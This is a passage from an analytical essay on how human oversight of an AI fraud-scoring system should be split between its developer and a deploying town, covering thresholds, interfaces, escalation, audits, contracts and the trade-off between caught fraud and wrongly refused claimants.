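The developer could recruit unusually good investigators for an experiment, so someone else should choose them. An update to the system may make the results outdated. Some errors are hard to define because experts disagree about what counts as fair. Small companies may not be able to afford the expertise, and uncertainty about the rules could discourage them from using AI at all. Yet Langer and colleagues warn that without clear standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept a justification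 written after the event.

One proposal is to combine checklists with experiments, using experiments where a checklist doesn't give a clear answer. But an office can clearly pass a checklist and still have poor oversight, so the amount of possible harm seems a better basis for deciding when to run experiments. A regulator could use checklists for most systems and require experiments for those that can take away someone's income, liberty or medical care.

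### Separate lists for developers and deployers

Two reports from 2026 on AI agents divide the practical work between the organisations that build agents and those that use them.

| Source | What developers should do | What deployers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Passi and Singh | Let users trace parts of an output to the steps behind it, give them usable controls, and show information that suits the task and the user | Secure access to records and independent reviews, give overseers time, training and authority, and organise oversight above the level of the individual user |
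| Mitchell and colleagues | Make users think before they approve, choose carefully which actions need approval, and monitor whether users are still paying attention | Train staff, have them practise without AI, schedule breaks and rotation, and remove targets that discourage careful checking |

The lists mostly divide tasks by control, giving developers those that require changing the software and deployers those that require changing the job. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better tools won't remove the need for the deployers' tasks, because no interface can fully prevent the fatigue of a long session or make up for a reviewer who lacks the skill for the task.

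The lists are sensible, but nobody has tested either one as a whole. They also don't settle who must act when the other organisation doesn't do its part. If the developer of the town's score never builds the single screen, the town may have to hire someone or stop using the score. If the town gives its investigator no time, the developer might still reduce the harm by making the software stop flagging new claims when the queue gets too long.

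The law may not close this gap. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) takes the looser reading of the EU's AI Act, under which deployers don't have to carry out the oversight measures that developers specify. Even on a stricter reading, the duties have been postponed, so they don't help yet. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* concludes that until late 2027, only contracts can settle whether there is really a human to fall back on.

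A contract could follow the lowest-cost principle if the town and the developer bargained well. The town could pay a little more for a better screen and save on staff. But claimants take no part in the negotiation, and one town has little influence over a developer with 100 customers. Towns that bought as a group could insist on the access to logs and the independent reviews that Passi and Singh recommend.

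### The town's fraud score, item by item

The principles lead to different answers for different parts of the town's system.

| Item | Who controls it | Who can fix it cheaply | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | The developer sets the default, and the town can change it if the software allows | The town | The town for its choice, the developer for an accurate forecast of the number of flags |
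| Interface | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Reasons shown | The developer | The developer | The developer |
| Caseload | The town | The town by raising the threshold, the developer by making checks quicker | The town, once the developer has told it how long a check takes |
| Training | The developer for material on the system, the town for staff time | The developer can write the material once for all towns | Each for its own part |
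| Escalation | The town inside the office, the developer for faults in the score | Each for its own part | The town for reporting faults, the developer for investigating and fixing them |
| Audit | The developer holds the system's records, the town holds the results of appeals | An independent auditor working for many towns | The developer for complete records, the town for having the audit done |

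The town should choose the threshold, because the choice means weighing missed fraud against wrong accusations. To choose well, it needs a forecast of how many claims each threshold would flag, which the developer can produce from the town's past claims. Here, a threshold of 70 means 400 flags a month and 80 means 240. If the town sees these figures, leaves the threshold at 70 and hires nobody, it should answer for the 160 claims that its investigator cannot check.

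The developer should provide the reasons for a flag, since the town can't extract them from the model. The town still has to judge whether a reason such as "shared address" is acceptable. It may know that shared addresses are common among recent migrants.

Escalation requires the most cooperation. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight: real-time oversight of individual outputs, systemic oversight, which looks for patterns and changes the system, and compliance oversight, which enforces laws and contracts. The investigator can clear the flag on a hostel resident, which is real-time oversight. Changing how the score treats shared addresses is systemic, so the developer has to do it. If the developer ignored the town's report, a compliance officer could use the contract to make it respond. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) leaves open whether developers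 should supply ready-made escalation routes with AI agents. They probably should for small deployers, since a town with one investigator is unlikely to design its own.

An audit would draw on the developer's records of how long each check took and how often the investigator disagreed with the score. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. If the town used the figures to rate the investigator, the investigator might leave files open on the screen to make checks look longer, which would make the figures useless. The contract could limit the town to using the figures to adjust the workload or the system.

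Wrongly refused claimants should not have to work out which organisation caused the error, because they can't tell whether the fault lay in the model, the threshold or the investigator's workload. The town made the decision, so the town should correct it and pay any compensation, then recover the developer's share under the contract. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* similarly argues that under data protection law, a reviewer's approval does not relieve the organisation of accountability. It treats mass approvals as evidence that the oversight design has failed.

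### When nobody can make oversight work

Sometimes neither organisation can provide adequate oversight. Suppose 2 percent of the town's claims are fraudulent. Before the town bought the score, its investigator checked 240 random claims a month, caught about five frauds and wrongly refused about five honest claimants, or 2 percent of the honest claimants checked. With the threshold at 80, 24 of the 240 flagged claims are fraudulent, and the investigator catches them all. But the investigator now expects fraud and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the honest claimants, or about 22 people. With the score, the investigator catches about 19 more frauds each month and wrongly refuses about 17 more people.

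The developer could try hiding the score and mixing in random claims, as DWP does. If that brought wrongful refusals back down to 2 percent, the score would be well worth using. If neither this nor better training helped, the town would have to decide whether stopping 19 frauds justified leaving 17 honest people without money, and many councils would reasonably decide that it didn't.

The town could also remove the investigator. Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, is puzzled that lawmakers so often want to require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in health care, transport and public administration. Where a system makes better decisions alone, a hurried reviewer can make them worse. Green's scheme would also leave most of the work to a trustworthy algorithm if the task needs little discretion. The town already pays low-scoring claims automatically.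 But if it automatically refused everyone with a score of 80 or above, it would refuse 216 honest people a month instead of 22.

Good oversight also can't justify a system that an organisation shouldn't use for other reasons. Green discusses a Black man in Detroit whom police wrongly arrested after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", but he had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time, and police used it almost exclusively on Black suspects. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but police leadership had chosen to give them the system. Green argues that even perfect oversight would not make such a system acceptable, and could make it harder for critics to get it removed.

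The duty not to use a system should fall mainly on the deployer, which can switch it off or refuse to buy it. The developer should also have a duty not to sell to offices that clearly can't meet the conditions under which it tested the system. If the town gave up a score that cost £24,000 a year, it could pay for another 80 hours of checking a month, enough for its investigators to check 160 more randomly chosen claims. They would catch about three more frauds, far fewer than with the score, and wrongly refuse about three more people.
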